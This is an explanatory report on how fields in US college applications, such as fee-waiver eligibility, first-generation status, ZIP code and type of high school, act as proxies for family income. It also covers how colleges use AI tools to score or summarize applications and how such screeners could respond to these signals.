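# Signs of Family Income in Applications and How Automated Screeners Respond to Them

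## Applications, automated screening and signs of family income

Most US college applications do not state the family's income. Families report it on separate financial aid forms, and many admissions offices read applications without seeing those forms. But many parts of an application tend to correlate with income, such as whether the applicant paid the fee, the parents' education, the home address, the high school, the essay and the list of activities. People who read thousands of applications a year learn to notice these signs. Software that scores, sorts or summarizes applications can also respond to them, and some colleges now use it. Employers used such software earlier, and Bloomberg's *Colleges Are Letting AI Bots Help Make Decisions on Who to Admit* (2026) presents admissions offices as copying hiring managers.

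### What a college application contains

Many applicants use the Common Application (Common App), an online platform where a student fills in one form and sends it to any of the participating colleges, which can add their own questions. The form asks for an address, a high school, the parents' education, activities and a personal essay. The House Committee on Education and Workforce, citing the Common App's own count, reports 9.4 million first-year applications through the platform for the 2025–26 season, 5% more than the year before.

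The high school also sends a transcript and a report on the school, and teachers send letters of recommendation. Caltech's *Verification of Submitted Materials* shows how much a file can contain. Besides the Common App form and school records, the college reserves the right to check essays, portfolios, research papers, awards, summer programs, recommendation letters and test scores.

*Policy and Practice in U.S. College Admissions* (Bloem, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey by the College Board, the nonprofit that runs the SAT entrance exam. It went to about 2,800 institutions in July 2025, and 345 answered. Nearly all (97%) required a transcript from every applicant, but only 44% required an essay and 36% a letter of recommendation. SAT or ACT scores were optional at 71%. Colleges that admit fewer than 40% of their applicants ask for more material that somebody has to interpret.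 Of these, 95% require or recommend essays and 88% require or recommend letters.

Colleges interpret applications through holistic review, weighing academic, personal and contextual facts together rather than applying a fixed formula. UNC-Chapel Hill's *Testing Policy*, for example, treats test scores as one factor among many. In the College Board survey, 88% of colleges used holistic review for at least some applicants. Some also used a formula (38%) or guaranteed a place to anyone who met criteria set by the state or university system (35%).

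Grades come first in holistic review. Of the colleges that use it, 87% call high school grades very important, and 69% say the same of course difficulty. Essays are at least somewhat important to 81% and extracurricular activities to 72%. The most relevant factor for this report is "contextual data" on the applicant's background, which 89% of the highly selective colleges rate as at least somewhat important. At those colleges, readers are meant to notice signs of hardship. How much the signs should count is left to judgment, so a program that takes over part of the reading has no agreed formula to copy.

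### Where colleges use AI

The College Board survey reported by Bloem and colleagues found that few colleges used AI to process or evaluate applications in the 2024–25 cycle. While 33% used chatbots and 18% used AI in recruitment, only 5% used it to sort and process applications, 3% to analyze written materials and 1% to score them. Around 270 colleges answered those questions, so 1% is about three colleges. Many more were considering these uses, with 16% considering automated scoring and 19% considering analysis of written materials. Only about one college in eight replied to the survey, and its data predate late 2026, so the figures are better as a starting point than as a measure of current use.

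The University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill was an early user of automated essay scoring. Its student newspaper, The Daily Tar Heel, obtained the contract, and the paper's article *Documents reveal UNC admissions has used AI to review grammar and writing* (2025) dates the practice to 2019. The university sends essays, without identifying information, to Measurement Incorporated, whose scoring engine grades them from one to four on mechanics, complexity and grammar. UNC supplied scores from its strongest evaluators to train the engine. Officials told the newspaper that evaluators see the score alongside the rest of the application and can override it, and that the office does not use it to make a first cut. The stated purpose was to free readers to concentrate on content.

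Virginia Tech (2025) cited the volume of applications when it announced that a language model would help score essays from the next cycle. The university had received 57,622 first-year applications for fall 2025, 10.2% more than the year before. Two people used to score each essay on a 12-point scale, and a third read it if their scores differed by more than four points. According to Virginia Tech's *FAQs* (2025), one person and one model now score each essay, and a second person scores it if they differ by more than two points. The model's score is used to confirm the human score, and people make all the admissions decisions. *After mass AI college-cheating freakout, many admissions offices are using it* (Gecker, 2025) reports that the university trained the model on past applicants' essays and its scoring rubric, and expected to save at least 8,000 hours of reading.

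The university says its researchers tested the model for accuracy and fairness. The two-point rule is a sensible check, but it only catches essays where the reader's score and the model's score differ. If readers in an office have always scored essays a little lower when the writing shows no sign of outside coaching, a model trained on their scores could well do the same, and the two scores would then agree.

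Other colleges use AI on transcripts or on the whole file. North Carolina State University told Holman (2025), in *AI is new tool for some universities and colleges*, that its tool summarizes key data from the application and transcript before a person reads the essay and reviews everything. Campus Reform's *USF set to analyze prospective students’ applications with AI* reports that the University of San Francisco signed a contract with CollegeVine for summaries of applications and essays. That university also says the software will not make final decisions. Stony Brook University in New York, which already uses AI on transcripts, was testing summaries of essays and recommendation letters in late 2025. An official there told Gecker that a summary might alert a counselor to an illness, a parent's death, or siblings to look after at home.

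Caltech uses an AI interview tool called VIVA. Applicants who submit research projects explain them on video to a chatbot, and faculty members review the recording. The Los Angeles Times reported that Caltech screened roughly 10% of recent early applicants with the tool. Caltech describes it as a test of whether the work is authentically the student's.

Georgia Tech's work comes closest to the subject of family income. USC's *Balancing the Potentials and Pitfalls of AI in College Admissions* mentions experiments at Georgia Tech with machine learning that would replicate admissions decisions. Gecker reports that by late 2025 the university was introducing a tool to read transfer students' transcripts. It was also testing a tool to find low-income students who may not have realized they qualify for a Pell Grant, the main federal grant for students from poorer families. That second tool presumably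 has to infer low income from other information in the student's records. The inference is meant to help the student, but another tool could use it differently.

Universities differ in whether and how they use AI in admissions. North Carolina Central University told Holman that it uses none at any point. The University of Washington Graduate School's *AI Usage in Graduate Admissions* (2026) forbids programs to use AI to rank, select or eliminate candidates, and requires them to tell applicants about any AI they do use and to review it every year for possible bias. Tech Newsday's *Ontario university uses AI and alumni to review competitive applications* reports that the University of Waterloo in Canada uses AI as a second layer of assessment for a written form, in programs where so many applicants have the same high grades that grades no longer separate them.

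The US colleges that describe their tools mostly stress that people make the decisions. Even if that is true, a summary or score can shape an officer's view of an application before the officer reads the file. For example, a summary that leads with the younger siblings at home makes a different first impression from one that leaves them out. Somebody has to test a tool to know whether it responds to family income.

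In a letter dated September 7, 2026 from its chair, Tim Walberg, the House Committee on Education and Workforce asked the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, to study how colleges use AI in admissions and scholarship selection and how widespread the practice is. The committee also asked how colleges check that the output is accurate and treats applicants impartially, and how they deal with applicants who use AI themselves. The letter cites reports that some colleges use AI, or are considering it, for final decisions, but it names no college and does not request an investigation of particular institutions. Walberg told Mitchell (2026), in *House Ed Committee Investigates How AI Affects College Admissions*, that the answers should help determine whether Congress needs to act. The letter does not mention family income, though the question about impartial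 treatment is broad enough to include it.

In October 2025, the heads of the House and Senate Judiciary committees asked the College Board about nonpublic algorithms in admissions and financial aid. According to MLex's *US lawmakers query College Board over enrollment management software* (2025), they were worried that colleges might use such software to maximize profits or coordinate prices.

### Terms for describing the link with income

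Socioeconomic status (SES) is a family's position in income, education and occupation. The three usually go together, but not always. A couple both finishing doctorates, for example, have a lot of education but may have very little money. Studies usually measure only one or two of the three, so a finding about "SES" may reflect only parents' schooling.

A proxy is a recorded field that correlates with something unrecorded. For example, colleges waive the application fee mainly for students who show evidence of low income, so a fee waiver is a proxy for low income on a form that doesn't ask about income.

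Household-level fields, such as parents' education, describe the applicant's own family. Area-level fields, such as ZIP code, describe where the applicant lives and have the same value for everyone there, so they can't distinguish a surgeon's daughter from a cashier's son who lives in the same area.

Correlation measures how closely two quantities move together, on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means no linear relation. Height and weight are positively correlated among adults because taller people weigh more on average, although many short people outweigh taller ones. Similarly, an application field can correlate with income across a group, but a guess about any one applicant's income based on that field can be wrong.

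An odds ratio describes how the odds of a decision change with a field in the application. The odds of admission are the chance of getting in divided by the chance of not getting in. Suppose a college admits 20% of applicants without a certain award and 30% of otherwise similar applicants who have it. The odds are 20/80, or 0.25, for the first group and 30/70, or about 0.43, for the second, so the odds ratio is about 1.7. A value of 1 would mean the award made no difference. The odds ratio here is larger than the ratio of the two chances of admission, which is 30/20, or 1.5.

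### How two weak signs add up

In an invented example, 300 of 1,000 applicants come from low-income families. Field A, a yes-or-no entry on the application, marks 70% of the low-income applicants (210 people) and 20% of the others (140 people). Of the 350 marked applicants, 210 are low-income, so a marked applicant has a 0.60 probability of being low-income, twice the 0.30 probability for applicants overall. A reader who assumed that every marked applicant was low-income would still be wrong about 40% of them.

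Now add a field B with the same two rates, and suppose that it is independent of A within each income group. In other words, once an applicant's income group is known, the mark in A says nothing more about the mark in B. Both fields then mark 70% of 70% of the low-income applicants (147 people) and 20% of 20% of the others (28 people). The whole pool divides like this:

| Marks on the application | Low-income | Others | Probability of low income |
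|---|---|---|---|
| Both A and B | 147 | 28 | 0.84 |
| Only one of the two | 126 | 224 | 0.36 |
| Neither | 27 | 448 | 0.06 |

Although each field is rather unreliable alone, 84% of applicants with marks in both are low-income. Of those with neither mark, 94% are not low-income, because a missing mark is informative too. The odds that an applicant in the pool is low-income start at 3 to 7. A mark is 3.5 times as common among low-income applicants as among the others (70% against 20%), so each independent mark multiplies those odds by 3.5. One mark raises them to 1.5, a probability of 60%, and two raise them to 5.25, or 84%. A mark in a third field of the same kind would raise the probability to about 95%.

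All of this assumes that the fields are independent. If B marks exactly the same people as A, the second mark adds nothing and the probability stays at 0.60. Most real fields fall between these two cases. If B copied A for a random half of the applicants and were independent of it for the rest, two marks would give about 0.68. The number of fields that hint at income is therefore a poor guide to how much an application reveals about it, which depends on how strong each hint is and how much it overlaps with the others. Overlap also means that deleting one field does not remove the information it shares with other fields, a problem known as redundant encoding.

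A screener, meaning any automated system that scores, ranks, admits or rejects applicants, can treat income groups differently without calculating any of these probabilities. For example, a screener without income figures might admit 10% of the applicants with both marks, 20% of those with one and 30% of those with none. It would then admit 48 of the 300 low-income applicants (16%) and 182 of the other 700 (26%). If the rates for two marks and no marks were swapped, it would admit 24% of the low-income applicants and 14% of the others. Neither rule uses income, but both produce a gap of ten percentage points between the income groups. A language model has no such written rule, so the only way to learn which group it favors is to give it applications and compare its decisions, as researchers did with four models in a simulated admissions office.

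## Fee waivers and first-generation status

The applications in that simulated office had two yes-or-no fields about the student's household, which recorded whether the student qualified for a fee waiver and whether the student was first-generation. In the US, applicants are usually considered first-generation if neither parent has a bachelor's degree. On most applications, these two fields are the closest thing to a statement of family income, but they measure different things and can be misleading in different cases.

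### Who qualifies for a fee waiver

A student who uses the Common App answers one question about fee waivers, which is whether at least one of nine criteria applies. On the 2026–27 form from Common App (2026), a student may qualify by:

- getting free or reduced-price school lunches under the federal program, or being eligible for them
- having an SAT or ACT fee waiver, or being eligible for one
- having a family income within the limits that the US Department of Agriculture (USDA) sets for school meals
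- belonging to a family that receives public assistance
- taking part in a public program for students from low-income families, such as Upward Bound
- living in subsidized public housing or a foster home, or being homeless
- being an orphan or a ward of the state
- having a Pell Grant, or being eligible for one
- producing a statement of support from someone such as a school official, a financial aid officer or a community leader

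Most of these criteria depend on income in some way, but the income limits differ. For school meals, the limit is the federal poverty guideline for the family's size multiplied by 1.3 (free meals) or 1.85 (reduced-price meals), as *Child Nutrition Programs* (USDA, 2026) explains. A family of four can earn up to $42,900 a year for free meals and $61,050 for reduced-price meals, according to *USDA Child Nutrition Program Income Guidelines* (2026), a table from Washington State's education office (OSPI). Qualifying for either is enough for the fee waiver.

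The Pell Grant limit is higher. According to Federal Student Aid, the office that runs the grants, students can qualify for the minimum grant with a family income of up to 275% of the poverty guideline, or 325% if their parent is single. The College Investor puts 175% of the guideline at $54,600 for a family of four in New York, so 275% is $85,800 and 325% is $101,400. A student from a single-parent family of four with an income of $100,000 could therefore truthfully answer yes.

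### One answer for very different incomes

The waiver field shows whether a family's income is above or below a cutoff, but not by how much. Families of four with incomes of $15,000 and $60,000 are both recorded as a yes, and families with incomes of $120,000 and $1.2 million are normally both recorded as a no. A screener therefore cannot use this field to rank applicants by income.

The income limit also rises with family size. Under the school-meal rules, a family of six on $80,000 qualifies, while a mother and son on $45,000 do not (they could qualify through the Pell rules instead). That is sensible if the purpose is to find families who would struggle to pay, but it means some families who qualify have higher incomes than some who don't. The school-meal limits are also the same in Manhattan as in rural Mississippi, where the same salary buys a lot more housing.

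Fee waivers mostly do not take wealth into account. The USDA counts income before tax, including child support, unemployment pay and withdrawals from savings. Its list does not include savings left in the bank or the value of a house. The federal aid formula counts some assets, but fewer than it used to. Ferguson reports in *ED Details 2026-27 FAFSA and Pell Grant Eligibility Changes* that from 2026–27 the formula excludes the net worth of farms where the family lives, family businesses with up to 100 employees and family fishing businesses. A student whose parents own a valuable farm could well qualify after a year of low income.

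### Self-report, unclaimed waivers and free applications

The answer to the fee waiver question starts as the student's own statement. Students are instructed to answer yes and sign, and the counselor then confirms their eligibility (Common App, 2025). Counselors confirm it only to the best of their knowledge, and few of them see a family's tax return. The 2025–26 form told students who met a criterion that they were eligible (Common App, 2025). The 2026–27 form says that they may be eligible and warns that some colleges may not accept the waiver.

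Colleges also differ in the evidence they require for a fee waiver. The University of Central Florida (UCF) accepts a counselor's confirmation for a Common App waiver, but students who use its own form must upload a document such as a tax return or proof of eligibility for school lunches. The Coalition for College, a group of colleges with its own application, requires no documents. According to BestColleges' *How to Get a College Application Fee Waiver*, it also grants waivers to veterans and serving members of the military, so a waiver there may not indicate anything about income.

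Some students who qualify for the waiver never claim it, and nothing in an application identifies them. A student may not know about the Pell criterion, or may worry that asking looks bad. Liaison's help page *Common App Fee Waiver* says "Definitely not!" to that worry and acknowledges that some government programs have websites that are hard to navigate. It also says that almost half of Common App colleges charge no application fee. A student who applies only to those colleges gains nothing by claiming the waiver.

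Errors also occur in the other direction. Some schools give free lunches to every student, whatever the family earns. Liaison tells these students that the school's policy alone does not qualify them, but some probably answer yes anyway.

A record of who paid the fee is an even worse proxy for family income. Colgate University charged no fee in October 2026, and the State University of New York took free applications from October 19 to November 2, according to San Ramon Valley High School's *For DOMESTIC first-year applicants*. According to the school's *College App Fee Waivers*, the University of Chicago waives the fee for anyone who applies for need-based aid, and La Sierra University waives it for applicants who meet with an enrollment counselor. A screener that received only "fee not paid" could not distinguish low-income applicants from those who applied during a free period or met with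 a counselor.

### From parents' degrees to family income

Congress treated first-generation status as a reason for help separate from low income, not as a measure of income. The term entered federal law in 1980 as part of the rules for TRIO, according to the Council for Opportunity in Education's *TRIO Defines First-Generation College Student*. The US Department of Education describes TRIO as eight programs for low-income students, first-generation students and students with disabilities.

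Under the Higher Education Act, a student is first-generation if neither parent completed a bachelor's degree. If the student regularly lived with and received support from only one parent, only that parent's education counts. The regulations for one TRIO program (Code of Federal Regulations, 2010) also include students who, before age 18, did not regularly live with or receive support from a natural or adoptive parent.

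Parents' degrees track income mainly because graduates earn more on average. A household with two graduates often has two graduate salaries, while a household with one parent has at most one. Family money also affects who gets a degree, since people who grew up with money are more likely to finish college. FirstGen Forward, an organization that promotes first-generation students' success, cites older federal data in which three-quarters of first-generation students had household incomes below $50,000.

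The link between parents' education and family wealth takes more than one generation to fade. The Postsecondary National Policy Institute (PNPI, 2026) cites Pew Research Center figures showing that college graduates whose parents had no degree had a median household wealth of $152,000, against $244,500 for graduates whose parents had one. Children of either group are not first-generation students, so the first-generation field does not distinguish between the two kinds of family.

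### One applicant pool, eight definitions

The definition of first-generation status matters. In *First-generation status in context, part two*, a brief from Common App's research team, Kim, Armstrong and colleagues (2024) applied eight definitions to the same 1,188,251 domestic first-year applicants from the 2022 season. They started from the Higher Education Act definition and changed one detail at a time.

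| Who counts as first-generation | Applicants | Change from standard |
|---|---|---|
| No parent has a bachelor's degree (standard) | 442,932 | – |
| No living parent has one | 445,402 | +0.6% |
| No living caregiver in the household, including step-parents, has one | 459,828 | +3.8% |
| No such caregiver has one from a US college | 519,659 | +17.3% |
| No such caregiver earned one from a US college before the student's birth | 606,001 | +36.8% |
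| No parent has an associate (two-year) degree or higher | 377,354 | −14.8% |
| No parent ever attended college | 304,338 | −31.3% |
| Fewer than two parents have a bachelor's degree | 709,850 | +60.3% |

Between 26% and 60% of applicants are first-generation, depending on the definition. Under the standard definition, 37% are. According to Common App's *Reports and insights*, the number of first-generation applicants by March 1, 2026 was 6% higher than the year before.

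Kim and colleagues used fee-waiver eligibility as a stand-in for low income. Under the standard definition of first-generation status, about 60% of first-generation applicants and 15% of other applicants were eligible. The rates were 66% and 20% under the strictest definition, in which no parent ever attended college, and 48% and 8% under the broadest. Both rates rise as the definition tightens because families in the middle move from the first-generation group, where they were among the better off, to the other group, where they are among the poorer.

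The gap between the income groups stays at 40 to 46 percentage points under every definition of first-generation status, so no definition separates the groups much better than the rest. However, an applicant marked no has an 8% chance of being waiver-eligible under the broadest definition and a 20% chance under the strictest. A screener trained on one college's definition would therefore misread the field in data from a college that uses a different one, without any sign of an error.

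Brian Heseung Kim, who led the research, told The Hechinger Report that the question to ask is "What kind of disadvantage are we trying to measure?" A parent who attended a US college for two years and dropped out may give more useful advice on how to apply than a parent with a degree from abroad, but the parent with the foreign degree may well have a higher income.

### What the parents' exact degrees add

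Common App applicants do not simply declare themselves first-generation. They enter each parent's education, and Common App works out the status from the answers. The entries contain much more information than the yes or no, as Kim, Armstrong and colleagues (2024), in *First-generation status in context, part three*, showed with 1,181,613 domestic applicants from the same season. Some of their rates of waiver eligibility were:

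| Parents' education | First-generation? | Eligible for waiver |
|---|---|---|
| Two professional degrees (such as law or medicine) | No | 3.2% |
| Two bachelor's degrees | No | 10.3% |
| Two associate degrees | Yes | 31.1% |
| One parent reported, with a doctorate | No | 32.5% |
| One parent reported, with a bachelor's degree | No | 52.2% |
| One parent reported, who never attended college | Yes | 81.4% |

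A student who reports one parent with a bachelor's degree is more likely to be eligible for a fee waiver than a student with two parents who have associate degrees, although only the second student is first-generation. The number of parents a student reports matters about as much as the parents' degrees. Among students whose parents' highest degree is a bachelor's, eligibility ranges from 10% when both parents have one to 52% when the student reports only one parent. This 42-point gap is nearly as wide as the 45-point gap between first-generation applicants (60.5%) and everyone else (15.4%).

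Kim and colleagues also found that the exact combination of parents' degrees predicted an applicant's grade average better than first-generation status, fee-waiver eligibility, type of high school and membership of an underrepresented racial or ethnic group did together. Hiding the first-generation label from a screener therefore removes very little information if the parents' degrees stay in the file.

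In *First-generation status in context, part 5*, Nolan, Freeman and colleagues (2026) followed 783,795 domestic applicants from the 2016–17 season for six years, comparing more than 30 combinations of parents' education. Among those who started at a four-year college on time, 58% of students whose only reported parent had no college experience finished a bachelor's degree, compared with 92% of students whose two parents both had doctorates. The rate was about 70% for students whose only reported parent had a bachelor's degree, much the same as for students with two parents who never went to college. The researchers suggest that colleges also consider single-parent status as a sign of socioeconomic background.

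### Five families that the fields describe badly

An applicant whose mother was an engineer in Manila and now works as a home health aide in New York is not first-generation under the standard definition, which counts degrees from any country. The table of definitions implies that 59,831 applicants, 5% of the pool, lived with caregivers whose only bachelor's degrees came from outside the US. When Kim and colleagues moved these applicants into the first-generation group, waiver eligibility fell from about 60% to 56% among first-generation applicants and from about 15% to 13% among the rest. Both rates can fall only if the reclassified applicants' families are, on average, poorer than other graduate families and better off than other first-generation families. For a family like the engineer's, waiver eligibility is a better guide to income than first-generation status.

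A second applicant's father has a law degree and left when she was two, and the mother who supports her never went to college. She is first-generation under the Higher Education Act, which counts only the supporting parent. On the form, her status depends on whether she lists her father. Nolan, Freeman and colleagues counted the degrees of every listed parent, including parents who had died or lived elsewhere. In *Common App Section by Section*, a guide for applicants, collegeapplicationguy advises students to use their judgment about whether to list such a parent. She can also state that she has limited information about him, as 12% of applicants in 2022 did about at least one parent. Two sisters could answer differently, giving a screener different information about the same family. The fee waiver depends on the mother's income plus any child support.

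In 2022, about 40% of first-generation applicants were not eligible for a fee waiver. Most of their families are probably not rich, since the child of a couple earning $95,000 between them would also be ineligible. But the group also includes applicants such as the child of a successful roofing company owner, where neither parent has a degree. A screener that treated all first-generation applicants as poor would be wrong about that child, who may still lack advice about college.

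Losing a job produces the opposite error. If two architects are out of work when their son applies, he is still not first-generation. A fee waiver can reflect the lost income, but only under some of the eligibility rules. Pell Grant eligibility is based on past income. Modesto Junior College explains that awards for 2026–27 compare income on the family's 2024 tax return with that year's poverty guidelines. College Essay Guy's *College Application Fee Waivers* suggests a supporting statement for students whose parents recently lost work, but a family new to hardship may not think to ask for one.

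A family of four on $61,500 is $450 above the limit for reduced-price meals, while a family on $61,000, in practically the same circumstances, qualifies. The student from the first family could still qualify under the Pell criterion if they know about it, but a two-parent family on $87,000 would be just over that higher limit. A sympathetic counselor can write a statement for either student. Close to the limits, whether a student gets a fee waiver probably depends as much on the advice they get as on their family's income.

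### What a screener can infer

Common App's figures for 2022 allow a rough estimate of how far the two fields overlap. If 37.3% of applicants are first-generation, and 60.5% of them and 15.4% of the others are eligible for waivers, 1,000 applicants divide like this:

| | Eligible for waiver | Not eligible | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-generation | 226 | 147 | 373 |
| Not first-generation | 97 | 530 | 627 |
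| Total | 323 | 677 | 1,000 |

The correlation between fee-waiver eligibility and first-generation status is about 0.47. About 70% of waiver-eligible applicants are first-generation. Figures in *First-generation status in context, part four* (Nolan, Armstrong and colleagues, 2025) imply the same share for the 2016–17 season, when both groups were a smaller part of the pool.

A screener without the waiver field could use first-generation status to guess its value. The probability of waiver eligibility is 32% overall, about 61% for first-generation applicants, and 15% for everyone else. Still, first-generation status helps only modestly in classifying individuals. Guessing that all first-generation applicants and no others are eligible would be right for 756 of the 1,000, while guessing that nobody is eligible would be right for 677.

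These numbers relate one proxy to another, because the briefs contain no family incomes. Nolan, Armstrong and colleagues call self-reported eligibility a "rough proxy" for low income. The link between first-generation status and income could be stronger than these numbers suggest if first-generation students more often fail to claim waivers they qualify for. It could also be weaker, because first-generation status can lead to a waiver through TRIO. *Who is eligible to participate in a Student Support Services project* (1996), in the Code of Federal Regulations, allows college students who need academic support to join that TRIO program because they are first-generation, with no test of income. Taking part in TRIO is then a reason to answer yes to the waiver question on a transfer application.

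An applicant who has a fee waiver and is first-generation very probably comes from a family with a low or modest income and no bachelor's degree, but a screener cannot tell whether that family earns $20,000 or $60,000. An applicant with only a waiver might be the child of a single parent with a degree, an immigrant engineer or an out-of-work architect, and in these cases the waiver is a better sign of present income than the parents' education. If an applicant is first-generation but has no waiver, the screener can infer little about income except that the family is probably above the waiver limits or did not claim a waiver. Low income is unlikely among the 530 applicants with neither, but their families range from just over the limit to very rich, and the two fields cannot separate them.

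First-generation status also predicts differences in outcomes that the waiver does not explain. Among students in the 2016–17 pool who started at four-year colleges, Nolan, Armstrong and colleagues found that 69% of first-generation students finished a bachelor's degree within six years, compared with 86% of the others. Among those not eligible for waivers, the figures were 76% and 88%, a gap of 12 points instead of 17. Income may still explain some of the remaining gap, since a first-generation family above the waiver limit is probably closer to it than a typical family with a college-graduate parent. The rest could come from schooling, advice at home or the colleges these students attend, and a screener given only the waiver and first-generation fields cannot distinguish between these causes.

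## ZIP codes and types of high school

ZIP code and high school correlate with family income because families with similar incomes tend to live near each other and send their children to the same schools. Both are area-level fields, so they are most misleading about families whose incomes are unusual for their area.

### How families sort by income

Housing prices are the main reason families with similar incomes live near each other. Builders often put up houses of similar size together, and many suburbs ban apartment buildings or require large lots. In a town where every house must have an acre of land, few families with children live on $40,000 a year.

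Public schools largely reproduce this pattern, because most districts assign children to schools by attendance zone. In 2019, 73% of US students in grades 1 to 12 attended an assigned public school, according to the National Center for Education Statistics' *Percentage distribution of students enrolled in grades 1 through 12*. Another 17% attended a public school their parents had chosen, and 9% attended a private school. Parents pay more for a house in the zone of a well-regarded school, and the higher price keeps poorer families out. The school then draws its students from richer homes, its test scores rise, and house prices in the zone rise further.

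Tuition separates families by income more directly. Education Next's *Who Goes to Private School?*, an analysis of five decades of surveys, found that in 2013, 16% of children from families at the 90th percentile of income attended private elementary schools, compared with 7% from middle-income families. For high-income families in cities, the figure was 24%. Murnane and Reardon (2018), in *Long-Term Trends in Private School Enrollments by Family Income*, found that the gap in private enrollment between high-income and middle-income families was more than three times as large in cities as in suburbs. Rich suburban parents can often get a school they like by buying a house near it, so they have less reason to pay tuition. A child at a suburban public school may therefore come from as rich a family as a child at a private school in the city.

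Money also affects what a school can offer. US school districts raise much of their budget from local property taxes, so at the same tax rate a district with expensive houses collects more per student. State and federal money offsets some of this difference, and in some states all of it, so schools in poor areas are not always poorly funded. But schools in rich areas also get donations from parents and can more easily keep experienced teachers.

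The type of high school also affects other parts of the application. A large suburban school may offer twenty Advanced Placement (AP) courses, which are college-level and have a national exam, while a small rural school may offer two. A counselor at an expensive private school may have forty seniors and can write a detailed letter about each one, while a counselor at a crowded public school may have several hundred students and also handle their timetables. Deleting the school's name from a file would therefore leave clues about the school in the transcript and the counselor's letter.

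### Common App applicants by ZIP-code income

Common App doesn't ask for household income, so its researchers use the applicant's ZIP code instead. In *End-of-season report, 2025–2026*, Hughes, Correa and colleagues (2026) check whether each ZIP code's median household income is above or below the national median. The ZIP code incomes come from the Census Bureau's American Community Survey, which pools five years of answers for these estimates, in this case 2019 to 2023.

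Common App (2026) reports that 32% of applicants in the 2024–25 season lived in ZIP codes with below-median incomes, up from 29% three years earlier. The organization aims for 50%. Hughes and colleagues report that in 2025–26, the number of first-year applicants from these areas grew by 8%, while the number from above-median areas grew by 2%. Those growth rates imply a share of about 33%.

In *Deadline update*, Magouirk, Freeman and colleagues (2023) sorted the country's ZIP codes into fifths by median income. By February 1, 2023, 55% of domestic applicants came from the richest fifth and 6% from the poorest. The gap in application rates is probably smaller than nine to one, because many poor ZIP codes are rural and have few residents.

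Students who apply early tend to live in richer areas, so the richest fifth supplied 61% of applicants in November of the same season. *Will More International Students Enroll Next Year?* (Palmer, 2026) reports that 913,107 domestic students had applied through Common App by November 1, 2026, compared with 908,867 a year before. If the earlier pattern still holds, the 2026 group is richer than the full season's applicants will be. A college that tuned a screener on its early applicants would be using an unusually well-off sample.

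In the 2023–24 season, Common App compared applicants from the two kinds of area. Those from below-median ZIP codes were:

- about 2.4 times as likely to be eligible for a fee waiver
- more than twice as likely to be first-generation
- more than twice as likely to attend a high school eligible for Title I, the federal program that funds schools with many low-income children

These are large differences, but 69% of that season's applicants lived in above-median areas. Applicants in below-median areas were 2.4 times as likely to qualify for a waiver, so the ratio of qualifying applicants in above-median areas to those in below-median areas was about 69 to 74 (31 × 2.4). This means 48% of the applicants who qualified lived in above-median ZIP codes, and a college that looked for low-income applicants only in poorer areas would miss them.

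If 32% of applicants were eligible for waivers, as in Common App's 2022 pool, 1,000 applicants would divide roughly like this:

| | Eligible for waiver | Not eligible | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below-median ZIP code | 168 | 142 | 310 |
| Above-median ZIP code | 155 | 535 | 690 |
| Total | 323 | 677 | 1,000 |

The correlation between waiver eligibility and living in a below-median ZIP code is about 0.31, compared with 0.47 for first-generation status. Guessing that everyone from a below-median ZIP code is eligible, and nobody else is, would be right for 703 of the 1,000 applicants, only 26 more than guessing that nobody is. A screener with the actual ZIP code could do somewhat better, because it could distinguish an area with a median income of $72,000 from one with a median of $200,000.

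### The average of a place and the income of a family

The ecological fallacy is the assumption that a person resembles the average of their group or area. The sociologist William Robinson gave an example in 1950, using the 1930 census. States with more immigrants had higher literacy rates, but immigrants were less likely to be literate than people born in the US. They had mostly settled in states where the native-born population was unusually literate.

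A screener commits the same fallacy if it treats every applicant from a ZIP code with a median income of $95,000 as if their family's income were $95,000. Half the households there have less than that, and some have far less. For every ZIP-code area, the Census Bureau publishes the number of households in each of 16 income bands, from under $10,000 to $200,000 or more, and a populous ZIP code usually has households in all of them.

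The median also includes many households without teenage children, such as retired couples, students sharing an apartment and young people in their first jobs, while the parents of a 17-year-old are often near their peak earnings. A ZIP code next to a large university can have a very low median even if most of the parents of teenagers there are professors and doctors.

Area figures can also miss changes in who applies. Magouirk and colleagues found that the number of first-generation applicants rose 36% between 2019–20 and 2022–23, while the number eligible for fee waivers rose 48%, probably in part because the waiver question was simplified. Yet the share of applicants from each income fifth of ZIP codes barely changed. Presumably many of the additional first-generation students lived in the same areas as earlier applicants, so a college that tracked only ZIP-code income would not have noticed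 the increase.

Smaller areas give better guesses. The Postal Service designed ZIP codes for delivering mail, and some contain more than 100,000 people. The Census Bureau designs census tracts for statistics, and a typical tract has about 4,000 residents. Suppose a ZIP code has 6,000 households in four tracts of equal size:

| Tract | Households below $60,000 | Households above $60,000 |
|---|---|---|
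| A | 1,050 (70%) | 450 |
| B | 750 (50%) | 750 |
| C | 450 (30%) | 1,050 |
| D | 150 (10%) | 1,350 |
| Whole ZIP code | 2,400 (40%) | 3,600 |

Someone who knows only the ZIP code does best by guessing that every household earns above $60,000, which is right 60% of the time. Someone who knows the tract can guess "below" for A and "above" for C and D, and will be right 70% of the time whatever they guess for B. This still misclassifies 450 households in A and 150 in D. Tract figures are also based on fewer survey responses, so a tract's published median can be far from the true one.

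An application includes the street address, which identifies the applicant's census tract. Landscape, a College Board tool that colleges used until 2025, described applicants' neighborhoods at this level. Keeping only the ZIP code, or only its first three digits, would make guesses about family income less accurate. This would help hide income but make it harder to find students from poor neighborhoods.

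### Public, charter, religious and independent schools

The percentages below come from the National Center for Education Statistics and show how the families of students in grades 1 to 12 differed by type of school in the 2019 federal survey. Charter schools are public schools that charge no tuition and operate outside the usual district management. "Nonsectarian" private schools have no religious affiliation and roughly match the schools that Common App calls independent.

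| | Traditional public | Charter | Religious private | Nonsectarian private |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all students | 85% | 5% | 7% | 2% |
| Family below the poverty threshold | 17% | 22% | 11% | 4% |
| Family below twice the threshold | 37% | 42% | 21% | 11% |
| A parent has a bachelor's degree or more | 43% | 39% | 66% | 78% |
| Black or Hispanic | 40% | 63% | 25% | 27% |

Twice the poverty threshold was about $52,000 for a family of four, slightly above the limit for reduced-price school lunches. The third row is therefore a rough count of the students who could have qualified for a fee waiver under the school-meal rules. These students make up more than a third of students at traditional public schools and about a ninth at nonsectarian private ones.

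Attending a public school is almost no indication of family income. In public schools, 63% of families are above the $52,000 line, compared with 64% in all schools together. Most children attend public schools, including about 88% of those from families above the line. Attending a nonsectarian school is much more informative, since 89% of the families there are above the line, but only one student in fifty attends one. The survey groups families earning $60,000 with those earning $600,000, so it probably understates how strongly the richest families favor these schools.

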